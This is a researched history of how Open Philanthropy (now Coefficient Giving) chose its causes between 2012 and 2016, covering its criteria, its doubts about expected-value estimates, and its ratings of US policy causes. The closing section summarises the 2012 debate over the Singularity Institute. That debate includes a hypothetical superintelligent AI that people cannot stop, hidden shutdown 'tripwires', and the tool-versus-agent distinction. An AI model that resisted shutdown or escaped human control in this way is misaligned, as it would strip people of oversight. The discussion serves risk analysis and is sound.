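# How Open Philanthropy chose its causes and came to prioritise AI risk, 2012–2016

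## Why GiveWell began choosing causes

Coefficient Giving is an American philanthropic funder and adviser that began as a research project inside GiveWell, a charity evaluator. Its founding donors are Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and it says it has helped them give away over $4 billion (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Between 2012 and 2016 its staff developed a way to decide what to fund. They compared "causes", meaning whole problem areas such as global health or climate change, by importance, neglect by other funders, and tractability (the chance that a funder's work would achieve something). In May 2016 they made the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) a major priority.

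Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld started GiveWell in 2007, after leaving their jobs and raising $300,000 from former coworkers. Karnofsky wrote most of the posts that record GiveWell's shift from charities to causes. He later became chief executive of Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, and left in April 2024. He now works at Anthropic, an AI company co-founded by his wife, Daniela Amodei, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* Alexander Berger, who carried out GiveWell's first investigations of causes, is now chief executive of Coefficient Giving.

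GiveWell Labs opened in September 2011 and was renamed the Open Philanthropy Project on 20 August 2014. At that point the new name was only a brand, not a separate organisation (Karnofsky 2014, *Open Philanthropy Project (formerly GiveWell Labs)*). The legal separation from GiveWell took effect on 1 June 2017 (Karnofsky 2017, *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization*). The organisation later dropped the word "Project", and on 18 November 2025 it became Coefficient Giving. According to *The Story Behind Our New Name* (Coefficient Giving 2025), "open" had stood for both a willingness to consider many causes and unusual transparency. In the early years staff published notes of nearly every conversation they had with experts, which is why so much of their reasoning survives.

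### The limits of evaluating charities

In *Some History Behind Our Shifting Approach to Research*, Karnofsky (2012) described two main features of GiveWell's original method and explained why he was loosening both. First, the method was passive. GiveWell looked for good existing organisations and sent them donations without conditions, and it designed no programmes itself. Second, GiveWell demanded empirical evidence that a donation would improve lives at a low cost. A recommended charity also needed "room for more funding", meaning a productive use for additional donations. Because GiveWell could not predict how much money a recommendation would bring in, it could only recommend charities able to use almost any amount.

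In its first year GiveWell invited applications from many kinds of nonprofit. Its staff found that the convincing evidence mostly concerned particular interventions, such as insecticide-treated bednets, and that few charities had data of their own that added much. They then reviewed the research on aid programmes and looked for charities that delivered the best-supported ones. By July 2012 Karnofsky did not expect to find more top charities soon. Strong evidence existed for only a small set of interventions, most of them in global health and nutrition, and governments usually ran these at large scale with help from a few big charities.

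During the search, GiveWell's staff also asked charities what they would do with more unrestricted money. To GiveWell's surprise, many had no definite answer and asked what it wanted to fund. Karnofsky had assumed that nonprofits set their own agendas and then looked for backers, much as companies do. He came to think that funders often set the agenda. If so, an evaluator who waits for good charities to appear depends on other funders to make good choices.

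GiveWell created GiveWell Labs to escape these limits. In *Announcing GiveWell Labs*, Karnofsky (2011) described it as open to any giving opportunity, whatever its form or sector. GiveWell planned to spend about a quarter of its research time on it, and donors had committed at least $1 million to whatever projects the staff would choose.

By then GiveWell had ties to a much larger donor. Tuna, a former *Wall Street Journal* reporter, and Moskovitz created their foundation, Good Ventures, in May 2011 (Arrillaga-Andreessen and Murray, 2015, *Good Ventures*). Tuna had joined GiveWell's board that April. In December she announced gifts to the two charities that GiveWell ranked highest: the Against Malaria Foundation would get $500,000, and the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative half that amount (Tuna, *Guest post from Cari Tuna*). The couple aimed to give away most of their net worth within their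 lifetimes. By June 2012 GiveWell and Good Ventures planned to act "as a single team" where their interests overlapped, though each kept full authority over its own resources (Karnofsky, 2012, *GiveWell and Good Ventures*).

GiveWell told its board in July 2012 that staff had been considering funding projects since February 2011, independently of Good Ventures. This suggests that the donors did not prompt the change of direction, though it is GiveWell's own account. The dates fit, since February 2011 was before Tuna joined the board and before the foundation was created. The partnership did change what kind of advice was useful. A foundation with a multibillion-dollar fortune behind it can hire specialists and work on a problem for years, so it can use advice about which problem to take up, while someone with a few hundred dollars to give needs the name of a charity.

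### The argument of May 2012

In a May 2012 blog post, later republished on Open Philanthropy's site, GiveWell argued for choosing causes deliberately. It described a typical large foundation as working in three steps. First, the founder or president picks broad areas, such as the environment or American education. Staff then talk to people in the field and form a strategy. Finally, they evaluate and work with grantees. GiveWell thought the second and third steps were sensible. But it argued that foundations took the first step almost entirely "from the heart", without any systematic review, and guessed that this step explained most of the variation in how much good philanthropists do.

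Suppose, for illustration, that one field offers ten times as much good per dollar as another. A grantmaker who doubles the usual return in the weaker field would still do only a fifth as much good per dollar as an average grantmaker in the stronger one. But if returns vary more among grants within a field than between fields, skill in picking grants matters more than the choice of field. GiveWell had no measurements of either kind of variation. It called its view a working hypothesis and proposed to study what philanthropy had achieved in the past and what it was currently funding.

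In *Philanthropy's Success Stories*, Karnofsky (2012) reviewed a published casebook of 100 high-achieving foundation initiatives since 1900. Nine of the 14 he found especially impressive dated from before 1950, although 78 of the 100 came after that year. One explanation he offered was that fields had become more crowded. American government spending on health rose from 0.26% of GDP in 1902 to 7.06% in 2009, and a foundation that wanted to pilot rural hospitals, as the Commonwealth Fund did in 1927, would no longer find the field so empty. He also noticed many cases where a foundation had picked an important and overlooked problem, and few if any where a clever strategy within the field seemed crucial. His intuition was that a funder's most important choice is which sector to work in.

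This evidence only weakly supports the hypothesis, for reasons Karnofsky acknowledged. The casebook contained no failures, it often gave little or no argument that a foundation had caused the good result, and its editors may not have dwelt on tactics. He called his notes loose impressions. Showing that the choice of cause drives results would require a record of foundations' failures as well as their successes in each field, and he could find none. Coefficient Giving still calls the choice of causes a philanthropist's most important decision, though it grants that charities within one field can also differ vastly in cost-effectiveness.

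### What the large foundations were funding

The study of present-day giving produced firmer facts. *What Large-Scale Philanthropy Focuses On Today* (Karnofsky, 2012) drew on two sets of data. The first was a sample of about $20 billion in grants from 2009 and 2010, which the Foundation Center, a group that tracks American foundations, had sorted by category. For the second, a GiveWell volunteer and Good Ventures searched the websites of the 100 largest independent foundations in the United States for their programmes and found enough information on 82.

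| Programme area | Foundations, of 82 | Share of money given |
|---|---|---|
| US school and preschool education | 46 | over 7% |
| US poverty | 42 | about 5% |
| Arts and culture | 30 | about 5% |
| US higher education | 25 | about 8% |
| Environmental conservation | 25 | about 4% |
| Health care delivery | 17 | about 20%, with biomedical research |
| Biomedical research | 14 | counted with health care |
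| Climate change and energy | 14 | about 1% |
| Nuclear non-proliferation | 2 | 0.1%, with all catastrophic risks except climate change |
| Biological threats | 1 | counted with nuclear |
| Other catastrophic risks | 0 | counted with nuclear |

The last rows concern global catastrophic risks, which are threats that could worsen humanity's long-term course, up to the end of industrial civilisation or human extinction. Two foundations worked on nuclear proliferation and one on biological threats, but none worked on any other such risk except climate change. In the $20 billion sample, 0.1% is roughly $20 million.

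GiveWell drew the categories to suit its own interests. It grouped together many kinds of help for poor Americans and separated out whatever it found intriguing, which makes the narrower categories look emptier. This has little effect on the finding here, because even the combined count for nuclear and biological programmes is at most three. A bigger limitation is that the survey covered large American foundations and left out governments, which also work on nuclear and biological dangers. A low count also doesn't show whether foundations overlooked a field or considered it and found nothing worth funding.

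GiveWell took the emptiness as a reason to look closer. In another post from May 2012, which Open Philanthropy also republished, it named four priority causes: global health and nutrition, which came first, scientific research, "meta-research" (improving the incentives that academic researchers face), and global catastrophic risks. GiveWell said it was not at all confident that these were the best causes, and that it had chosen them partly for what it could learn from them. It also said it knew of no established philanthropist who chose causes by listing the options and comparing them explicitly, though it acknowledged that many had picked excellent causes by other means.

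GiveWell reasoned that a global catastrophe would harm nearly everyone, so no company or single community has good reason to pay for enough prevention. Governments have some reason to act, but no natural interest group lobbies them. Philanthropy might fill the gap, and GiveWell thought it could plausibly do as much good per dollar as global health work, or more, because the disasters are so large. The post did not mention AI, which belonged, if anywhere, among the other threats that none of the 82 foundations worked on.

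This comparison relies on expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A programme certain to save 100 lives and a project with a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving 100,000 have the same expected value. GiveWell had always spoken of expected good per dollar, but it had applied the idea where evidence could establish the probabilities. With catastrophic risks, the probabilities are small and mostly a matter of judgment. GiveWell conceded that it seemed extremely difficult to judge whether such projects had succeeded, since they concern events that will probably not happen anyway.

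Some of GiveWell's followers objected to the new direction because they feared that its staff would take on too much, and that in fields without good data they would rely on intuition and become less systematic and transparent. Karnofsky (2012), in *Objections and Concerns About Our New Direction*, accepted that the second risk was real. He replied that the best opportunities need not be where measurement is easiest, and that GiveWell could hardly promote rigour throughout philanthropy if it practised rigour only in the easiest case. This is a good reason to look beyond global health, but it gives less assurance that GiveWell's judgments in other fields would be sound. As a safeguard, Karnofsky proposed publishing the reasoning and its key assumptions so that others could criticise them.

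### From charities to projects to causes

In 2012 the founders spent much of their time re-examining the evidence on bednets and deworming. Karnofsky (2013), in *GiveWell's Plan for 2013*, admitted that work on new causes had fallen well short of their hopes. He suspected that GiveWell now had two audiences, one of which valued only the traditional recommendations. By May 2013 Good Ventures was the definite first client for the cause work, and GiveWell had also changed its mind about what to evaluate.

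GiveWell started by rating charities. With GiveWell Labs it turned to projects, because many organisations are too varied to judge as a whole. For example, a donor may want to fund one professor's research without giving unrestricted money to the university. Karnofsky (2013), in *Refining the Goals of GiveWell Labs*, explained the further move to causes. He defined a cause, roughly, as a set of problems or opportunities where the people and organisations working on them are likely to interact, and where evaluating many of them requires knowledge of overlapping subjects. This definition is practical because it marks out what a funder has to learn to judge any single grant within a cause.

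Karnofsky came to this view through experience. In 2012 GiveWell tried to assess the Cochrane Collaboration, which reviews medical evidence and whose work the staff already knew well. They found that they had to survey who else funded such work to get even a basic sense of its situation. When they looked at proposals in fields they did not know, their assessments changed substantially with each new piece of information. Karnofsky also stopped treating a shortage of projects ready for funding as a sign that a cause could not use money, since a funder may have to commit to a field before good projects appear. He thought a commitment of several years might be appropriate.

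Karnofsky cited the fact that nearly every major foundation worked by cause as a reason for GiveWell to do the same. GiveWell had criticised foundations a year earlier, but for how they chose their causes, not for working by cause. Karnofsky also acknowledged other ways to give well. A donor could follow formal evidence wherever it led, which he thought was mostly back to global health, or could support outstanding people, which he thought was hard to do systematically beyond one's own network.

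Berger began with brief reviews of climate change, migration within and between countries, and the detection of asteroids near the Earth, and hoped to finish about one new review a month. When GiveWell rated charities, a weak organisation was a reason to look elsewhere. A funder evaluating causes could think poorly of the only organisation in a field and still decide that the field needed money, perhaps to create better organisations. Karnofsky's sceptical review of an AI-risk organisation dates from 2012, before he had switched from evaluating charities to evaluating causes.

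## The three criteria and how they were combined without a formula

As GiveWell moved from charities to projects and then to causes, it also changed what it looked for. It published its first criteria for GiveWell Labs in October 2011, while it still planned to pick single projects. In Open Philanthropy's *GiveWell Labs*, a reprint of that post, staff listed five things they wanted:

1. Upside: the potential to go extremely well, for example by producing knowledge that many others could use.
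2. A high likelihood of success, which staff would judge chiefly by how similar work had gone before.
3. Accountability: specific deliverables, so that GiveWell could recognise a failure, discuss it in public and learn from it.
4. People in whom GiveWell had confidence.
5. Room for more funding, which here meant that the project would not happen without GiveWell's money.

GiveWell had no explicit formula for weighing the criteria. Broadly, it wanted a project to be strong on either upside or likelihood of success, and on either accountability or people. Room for more funding was always required. A long shot with a large upside could therefore qualify, and so could a safe project with modest potential. Staff also liked leverage, meaning that their money would draw in money from other donors, but they cared much less about it. They would rather fund a great project by themselves than a weak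 one with a 100:1 match.

In May 2012 GiveWell drew up a different list of criteria for causes, which Open Philanthropy later republished. A good cause had a large gap between the world as it is and a better world that one could describe. It lacked people who could close the gap by other means, such as paying for the work themselves or pressing a government to do it. It had few other strong philanthropists, and those it had were getting good results. GiveWell included good results because a field full of strong funders may have no good projects left, but if they keep finding excellent ones, there may be more to find.

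In this list, upside became the size of the gap, and room for more funding became two questions about who else might act. The list omitted accountability and people, presumably because they describe a project or an organisation and have no obvious meaning for a whole field. More surprisingly, it also omitted likelihood of success. Apart from the results of existing funders, nothing in the list bore on whether a new funder could make progress, and GiveWell allowed for visions that might be impossible, such as a world in which no one dies of cancer. That same month, Karnofsky (2012), in *GiveWell Labs Update and Priority Causes*, reduced the choice to "potential impact" and "underinvestment by other philanthropists".

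In May 2013, Karnofsky restored the missing question. He now planned to ask of every cause what the problem was, what the possible interventions were, and who else was working on it. He wanted causes that received unusually little philanthropic money given their importance and tractability, and he expected the answers to involve judgment calls.

A year later these questions had become the three criteria. Karnofsky defined them for political causes in *Narrowing down U.S. Policy Areas*, a post from May 2014. Importance was the humanitarian benefit that a small, medium or large "victory" would bring. Tractability was the prospect of achieving such a victory in the short or long term. Crowdedness was how much of the existing advocacy pushed for similar goals, and whether it left gaps. Room for more funding had changed the least of the five criteria from 2011.

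Karnofsky also described how staff arrived at the criteria. They kept a working list of criteria and a separate, overall sense of which causes looked best, and they often revised the list to match the sense. They then gathered information under the revised criteria, which changed their view of the causes. This is a sensible way to learn in an unfamiliar field. But because staff had partly fitted the criteria to causes they already liked, a good fit between the criteria and the causes GiveWell chose is weak evidence that the criteria produced the choice.

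### The case against explicit estimates

In the October 2011 post, GiveWell decided against estimating how much good a dollar would do in each cause and ranking the causes by the result. It referred readers to Karnofsky's post from that August, GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), which criticises people who build an expected value out of rough guesses and then take it at face value because the guesses are as likely to be too low as too high. One of his examples was the claim that charities working to prevent human extinction must be the best, because saving humanity is worth so much that any imaginable chance of success would be enough.

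His simplest illustration was a choice of restaurant. One has 3 reviews averaging 5 stars, and another has 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Nearly everyone would trust the second score more, but a person who ranks by the raw average has to pick the first restaurant. BeerAdvocate, a website that ranks beers, handled the problem with a formula:

weighted rating = (v × R + m × C) ÷ (v + m)

Here v is the number of reviews a beer has, R is their average, and C is the average across the site, which was 3.66 at the time. The site set m at 10, which is like starting every beer with ten imaginary reviews at the site average. With the same m and C, the restaurant with three perfect reviews would score 3.97 and the one with 200 reviews would score 4.70.

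Charities have no count of reviews, so Karnofsky asked Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, to work out a more general version. It starts with a "prior", the value one would expect an action to have before seeing any estimate of it. Suppose the prior is a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1. Someone then estimates the action's value at X, with an error that also follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation of s. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence, averages the prior and the estimate, giving more weight to the more precise one. Here the adjusted value is X ÷ (1 + s²). An estimate of 10 shrinks to 8 if s is 0.5, to 5 if s is 1, and to about 0.1 if s is 10.

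The effect is strongest for the most extreme claims. In the thought experiment Pascal's Mugging, a stranger demands a few dollars and threatens to harm an unimaginable number of people by magic if refused. Someone who relies on raw expected value seems bound to pay, since a large enough threat outweighs any doubt. Karnofsky assumed that the error in such a claim is about as large as the claim itself, so that s equals X. The adjusted value is then X ÷ (X² + 1), which is 0.5 for a claim of 1, about 0.1 for a claim of 10, and about 0.001 for a claim of 1,000. Above 1, the adjusted value falls as the claim grows. Someone who cautiously assumed a 99.99% chance that a claim of one million was worthless would still value it at 100, whereas its value under the formula is about one millionth.

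In the comments on GiveWell's post, Toby Ord, a philosopher at the charity-recommending group Giving What We Can, agreed that rough estimates need adjusting but thought the bell curve was the wrong shape for cases like the mugger's. The shape matters a good deal for catastrophic risks, because a bell curve makes extreme outcomes almost impossible before any evidence arrives. A prior that left more room for them would discount large claims less steeply. Karnofsky replied that the bell curve was a better approximation than Ord allowed and that most of his own argument did not depend on it. The principle that shakier estimates deserve less weight holds without the bell curve, but the result that bigger claims are worth less is much more vulnerable to Ord's objection.

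Ord also pointed out that the argument doesn't count against maximising expected value, if it is calculated correctly. Amodei accepted this but thought it missed the practical difficulty. He wrote that maximising expected value was fine as a goal but often impractical as a method, much like trying to explain the Second World War by simulating every particle on Earth, which is possible in principle.

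If a Bayesian adjustment is the right correction, GiveWell could have made it with a formula. Karnofsky thought this was rarely possible, because nobody knows what prior to use. A deworming charity might be compared with the average deworming charity, the average health charity or the average of all charities, and GiveWell had none of those figures. Another commenter, David Barry, showed how much the answer depends on such choices. He took a published estimate of about $100 per life saved and assumed that it came from the best 5% of charities. If costs vary ten-thousandfold across the middle 95% of charities, a typical charity saves a life for about $4,500. If they vary only tenfold, the figure is about $260. (Barry later noted that he had left out a step, the adjustment of the $100 estimate itself.)

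Karnofsky therefore preferred to state his intuitions openly, and in 2012 he would offer critics of GiveWell's new direction much the same safeguard. He acknowledged that people can use gut feeling as an excuse to believe what they like, and that outsiders can check a formula more easily. He put more weight on conclusions that several unrelated lines of analysis supported, because such analyses are less likely to share the same errors. This helps explain why GiveWell rated causes on several criteria.

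GiveWell's own attempts at calculation had also disappointed its staff. In September 2012, GiveWell's *Updated thoughts on our key criteria* reported that its estimates were very sensitive to small changes in basic assumptions. Outside global health, it was generally impractical to connect anything measurable with better lives. An education programme may raise test scores, for instance, but it is hard to say how much a higher score improves anyone's life. GiveWell kept making such estimates, mainly to check that it had considered every step between a programme and its benefits and to catch extreme differences.

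A commenter called Jonah S. made a strong reply to this in 2011. Philanthropic projects may differ in value by many powers of ten, and people are bad at intuitively telling a thousandfold difference from a tenfold one. On a scale that stops at "very high", two causes can share the top rating even though one matters a thousand times more.

GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014) defended limiting the weight of any one factor. In "sequence thinking", a person builds one model of a decision, makes a best guess at each step and accepts the conclusion. In "cluster thinking", a person looks at the decision from several angles, such as a rough calculation, expert opinion and the record of similar projects, and caps the influence of any angle that is very uncertain. With that cap, a shaky argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising as global poverty gets no more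 weight than an equally shaky argument that it is 10 times as promising. GiveWell reasoned that one missing or badly guessed step can ruin a long calculation, and that successful forecasters usually combine several models. It still valued sequence thinking for generating and discussing ideas, because sequence thinking makes assumptions visible.

GiveWell admitted that cluster thinking can have strange results. For example, a donor might give as much weight to one charity being better run as to another having a goal 200 billion times as important. This mostly disadvantages causes like catastrophic risk, where the size of the stakes is the main argument. To persuade GiveWell, an advocate of such a cause had to make the argument less uncertain, because arguing that the stakes were even larger or that nobody had found a flaw in the reasoning would not be enough.

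### The ratings of American policy causes

Karnofsky gave the fullest account of how the three criteria were used when he wrote about American policy. He thought staff could judge them only at "low resolution". They could sort policy areas into enormously important, reasonably important and relatively unimportant, with limited confidence, but could say little more. For tractability, they could identify causes with an unusual opening for change and causes stuck in a crowded stalemate, and they put the rest in between. Staff had made rough numerical estimates of importance, but Karnofsky, in *Potential U.S. Policy Focus Areas*, called these "extremely non-robust" and arguably little better than intuition.

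Because the ratings were coarse, GiveWell combined them by looking for a cause that clearly stood out on one criterion and did at least as well on the other two as other causes that stood out on the same criterion. A hugely important cause, for example, had to be at least as tractable and uncrowded as other hugely important causes. Causes with a rare political opening and nearly empty fields were likewise compared with others of their own type. Karnofsky could imagine any of these types turning out to be best for a philanthropist, since any one of the criteria might prove easier to judge reliably than the others.

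Karnofsky (March 2015) kept this rule in *Open Philanthropy Project Update* and pointed readers to a public spreadsheet of priorities. In a later version of the spreadsheet, dating from after a criminal justice specialist had started work, staff rated 24 causes, nine of which are in the table. "Generalist" means that existing staff, who covered many subjects, would look for grants, and 1 is the higher priority.

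| Cause | Importance | Tractability | Crowdedness | Need for a specialist | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice reform | Moderate | Unusual window of opportunity | Moderate | High | Full-time focus |
| Labor mobility | Very high | Appears low | Very low | Low | Generalist priority 1 |
| Macroeconomic policy | High | Highly uncertain | Low | High | Generalist priority 1 |
| Land use reform | Moderate | Highly uncertain | Very low | Low | Generalist priority 1 |
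| Foreign aid policy | High | Highly uncertain | Moderate | Moderate | Generalist priority 2 |
| Organ donation | Low to moderate | Highly uncertain | Very low | Low | Generalist priority 2 |
| Tax policy | High | Appears low | Moderate | Moderate | Not prioritised |
| Redistribution and economic security | High | Highly uncertain | Moderate | Moderate | Not prioritised |
| Climate change | High | Highly uncertain | High | High | Not prioritised |

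Karnofsky had explained the main ratings in May 2014. Criminal justice reform had an opening because American incarceration was historically high, crime was falling, state budgets were tight, and some conservatives had begun to favour shorter sentences and fewer prisoners. Marijuana policy, same-sex marriage and surveillance also had openings, but he judged criminal justice at least as important as any of them and no more crowded.

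Labor mobility, which meant letting more people move to richer countries to work, stood out for its importance. Such a move can multiply a person's income several times, and Karnofsky cited academic estimates that enough additional migration could create value equal to around 50% of world GDP. He had found no other philanthropist who funded it to reduce poverty. But American immigration policy as a whole was crowded and bitterly contested, so the rating of "very low" crowdedness depended on defining the cause narrowly.

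Climate change was also highly important, but by GiveWell's estimates it was not clearly more important than labor mobility or macroeconomic policy, and it attracted far more philanthropic attention. It therefore ranked lower under the rule. Karnofsky left the risk of warming far worse than mainstream projections to a separate review of catastrophic risks.

Some pairs of causes in the table differ in only one rating, so they come close to a controlled comparison. Macroeconomic policy and climate change differ only in crowdedness, and staff prioritised the less crowded one. Land use reform and organ donation differ only in importance, and foreign aid policy and tax policy differ only in tractability. In both of these pairs, the cause with the better rating had the higher status. So each criterion seems to have affected a cause's priority when the other two were equal.

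The ratings alone did not determine which causes became priorities. Foreign aid policy and redistribution have identical ratings on all three criteria and on the need for a specialist, yet of the two, staff prioritised only foreign aid policy. This was probably because staff already had possible grantees in mind for foreign aid, while redistribution still needed investigation, as another column shows.

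Labor mobility and criminal justice reform are harder to compare, because labor mobility rated better on importance and crowdedness and criminal justice reform only on tractability. Open Philanthropy made a full-time hire for criminal justice reform, not labor mobility. Under the rule, staff compared criminal justice reform with other causes that had political openings, and labor mobility with other causes of great importance, so they never had to say how much importance was worth a given amount of tractability. The hire therefore doesn't show that Open Philanthropy valued a political opening more than importance and neglect together.

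A scoring system would have produced an answer, but an arbitrary one, because nothing in the evidence showed which scale was right. Suppose staff had scored labor mobility 4 for importance, 1 for tractability and 4 for neglectedness, scored criminal justice reform 2, 3 and 2, and multiplied the scores. Labor mobility would have won by 16 to 12. If they had given criminal justice reform 5 for tractability instead of 3 because of its unusual window of opportunity, it would have won by 20 to 16.

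Open Philanthropy decided whether to hire for a cause mostly by whether the work needed a specialist. Karnofsky explained in March 2015 that criminal justice reform had many organisations to fund and many places to work, from state laws to local experiments, and a full-time expert could choose among them far better than a generalist. Macroeconomic policy needed an expert because the subject was complicated. In labor mobility and land use reform, so few people and organisations shared Open Philanthropy's aims that he could not envision enough valuable work to fill a full-time job, and he expected trouble finding someone suitable in such small fields. Staff would stay in touch with both fields and wait for large opportunities. Staff also added a column for "venues", because a cause that state and local governments can act on gives a funder more options, though it is more complicated to work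 in.

Full-time status therefore partly reflected how much work a cause could absorb then. Having few others working on it counted in a cause's favour, but could also leave a funder with nobody to hire and little to fund. In May 2014 Karnofsky hoped to commit to one to three policy causes by the end of the year. By March 2015 he preferred a longer list, and looked for a strong cause that also offered a strong candidate to hire or a strong grant to make.

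### Proxies for the value of an extra dollar

A month after the decision on AI, Dickens (2016) argued in *Evaluation Frameworks* that people often misused the three criteria. A donor wants to know how much good an additional dollar will do (its marginal impact), and the criteria are only clues to this. A bigger problem probably leaves more good to be done, a neglected field is more likely to still have its best opportunities, and the same effort brings more progress in a tractable field. But this doesn't justify scoring a cause on each criterion and adding up the scores. A cause with 5 for importance, 5 for neglectedness and 0 for tractability would get 10 points and beat a cause with 3 on each, even though money spent on the first would achieve nothing.

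Open Philanthropy did not add scores, but its rule had a related weakness. Because staff compared hugely important causes with one another, the least hopeless could pass even if all were close to hopeless. This was a real risk. Karnofsky noted in 2014 that the strongest contenders for "most important" tended to do poorly, or at best ambiguously, on the other two criteria. He still saw reasons to take up at least one of them. Staff might be badly wrong about tractability and crowdedness, and perhaps a committed funder could find a way to help in any field. If so, importance would be the criterion a funder could judge best.

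The ratings also overlap, as Karnofsky acknowledged. Judging how much a victory would be worth requires some idea of what victories are possible, and that is partly a question of tractability. Large gaps in existing efforts are also a reason to expect a newcomer to make progress, so a funder who rates an empty field as uncrowded, and then as tractable because it is empty, counts the same fact twice.

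Dickens also thought that donors mostly choose between interventions, such as deworming children or lobbying for an immigration bill, while the criteria assess problems rather than solutions. He wrote that a donor who knows enough to estimate an intervention's impact directly should do that instead of using the criteria. One commenter proposed applying the criteria to the best intervention in each cause, because an unpromising field may contain one excellent idea that nobody has tried. Another defended judging whole causes, arguing that money goes to organisations, which may change their methods or invent new ones, so it helps if the same cause offers other good opportunities.

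GiveWell had accepted the central point years earlier. When a reader asked in September 2012 whether its criteria were just stand-ins for a cost-effectiveness calculation it could not do, GiveWell replied that in principle they were. But staff would spend most of their effort finding gaps that other funders had left, and use rough estimates to choose among them. This is a fair defence if the criteria are easier to judge than cost-effectiveness itself. That seems right for crowdedness, since staff can count funders and organisations. It is more doubtful for tractability. In the policy spreadsheet, staff called tractability "highly uncertain" for 20 of the 24 causes, so the rating did little to distinguish most of them.

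Coefficient Giving's *Cause Selection* (2018) replaces "crowdedness" with "neglectedness", so that a high rating is good on all three criteria. By then, causes that passed a first review got a deeper one, in which staff judged whether there were enough grants above a minimum "bar" for cost-effectiveness to justify hiring someone. Open Philanthropy's *Exploring Cause Prioritization in the Journal of Economic Perspectives* (2024) introduced a paper by Emily Oehlsen, who ran its work on global health and wellbeing. In that part of its giving, Open Philanthropy used the three criteria alongside a second principle, equalising marginal returns, which means moving money between areas until the last dollar in each does the same amount of good. This brings back the explicit comparison that GiveWell had distrusted in 2011, for the part of the portfolio where measurement is easiest.

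Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* (2025) describes the criteria as "proximate metrics" for cost-effectiveness. GiveWell told its reader much the same in 2012. But Coefficient Giving says that over the past decade it has come to place significantly more weight on importance, because large problems can offer more chances to do good even when they are hard. It now places somewhat less weight on tractability, because a problem that looks hopeless in a funder's second year may become tractable by the fifth. It still prefers neglected causes but will enter a crowded field if the problem is important enough.

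Its example for tractability is its early support for the "Yes In My Backyard" movement, which campaigns for more housing and has since won major reforms in New York and California. Staff had rated the broader cause, land use reform, "highly uncertain" for tractability, "very low" for crowdedness and only "moderate" for importance. The example therefore supports giving less weight to tractability, but doesn't show that importance deserves more.

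## The 2012 review of the Singularity Institute

The Singularity Institute, renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, was a small nonprofit that worked on the danger from machines more intelligent than people. GiveWell's followers had repeatedly asked GiveWell to evaluate it, but it fell outside GiveWell's scope until GiveWell Labs opened. On 11 May 2012 Karnofsky answered them on LessWrong, a forum about rational thinking that had grown around the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) declined to recommend the institute. He thought its work would most likely not affect the risk of human extinction and that, if it did, it would increase the risk. Other GiveWell staff agreed with the decision, but he took sole responsibility for the arguments. Dario Amodei and Cari Tuna were among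 those who read a draft.

### The conversations of 2011

Karnofsky had first met supporters of the institute in 2007. He described his early views in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016). He found the subject fascinating and thought it deserved more serious attention, but he felt unqualified to judge the institute's ideas. Few people with relevant expertise endorsed them, and he took this as a sign that there were strong counterarguments he did not know about. Staff also seemed to consider building such a machine themselves, well ahead of everyone else, which he thought unrealistic. In a 2010 GiveWell blog post, he wrote that he did not see the institute as a strong opportunity for donors but intended to learn more.

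In February 2011 Karnofsky interviewed Jasen Murray and others from the institute, and began by asking for a list of everything it was doing. The first project listed in the notes he compiled (Karnofsky 2011) was a plan to assemble a panel of eminent experts to make sense of the research on subjects such as diet and nutrition. This had no obvious connection with AI, and a year later he complained about the gap between the institute's goals and its activities.

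Karnofsky also had a long exchange that year with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and one of the institute's major donors. Tallinn wanted research into safety tools such as "tripwires", automatic mechanisms that an AI wouldn't notice and that would shut it down if it behaved unexpectedly. He admitted that the value of such tools was hard to judge while nobody knew how soon they would be needed. Karnofsky replied that this was exactly his issue. He also compared some of the institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet was in use (Tallinn and Karnofsky 2011).

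Karnofsky also tried out his own idea that a very powerful AI could give advice without acting on it. Friends in technical fields often found this intuitive, and none of the institute's supporters gave him a good reason to think that AI would work differently. In Open Philanthropy's 2016 account, he wrote that he came to suspect this was the missing counterargument that explained why experts had stayed away.

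### An AI with a safe goal

The review began with Karnofsky's own summary of the institute's case, which ran roughly as follows:

1. Within 20 to 100 years, someone may build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a computer vastly more intelligent than people in every relevant way.
2. It will probably have a "utility function", a rule that scores possible outcomes, and will act to get the highest score.
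3. It will be so powerful that people cannot stop it from reshaping the world.
4. Almost any scoring rule would lead to disaster, because the things people value are a tiny part of what is possible.
5. Someone must therefore work out in advance how to write a rule that fits what people want. The institute called such a rule, and an AI that followed it, "Friendly".

Karnofsky first supposed that the institute had done everything it hoped to do. In this scenario, it had built the AI and had a formal argument that the scoring rule was Friendly, and 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument. He still put the chance of disaster above 90%. He borrowed a comparison with cryptography from Wei Dai, a LessWrong commenter. Researchers sometimes prove that a code is secure and later find a mistake in the proof, or in the definition of "secure", even after decades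 of practice with such proofs. An AI could also have a safe goal but a false picture of the world, and the error might appear only after the AI had changed its surroundings a great deal. Karnofsky thought complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way.

Karnofsky admitted that he had no tight argument for the 90% figure, and Yudkowsky asked how he could possibly know it. Yudkowsky argued that human values are complicated but not infinitely so, and that able people who checked the work might well find the errors. He wanted a proof to show that an AI would keep its goals while it rewrote its own code. Choosing the right goals was a separate and larger task, and he had never expected a proof to guarantee safety.

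Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, accepted most of the objection. He said the institute had always considered the problem very hard and had claimed only that its research could reduce the danger. This reply is fair but incomplete. If even a careful project would probably end in disaster, there is more reason to worry about AI, unless people can build it in a safer way, as Karnofsky thought they could.

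### Tools and agents

Karnofsky's example of a safer design was Google Maps. It scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the user can follow it, change the settings or ignore it. He called such software a "tool" and contrasted it with an "agent". Both first calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. A tool then presents the result to a person, including the likely consequences and some alternatives, whereas an agent carries out the action.

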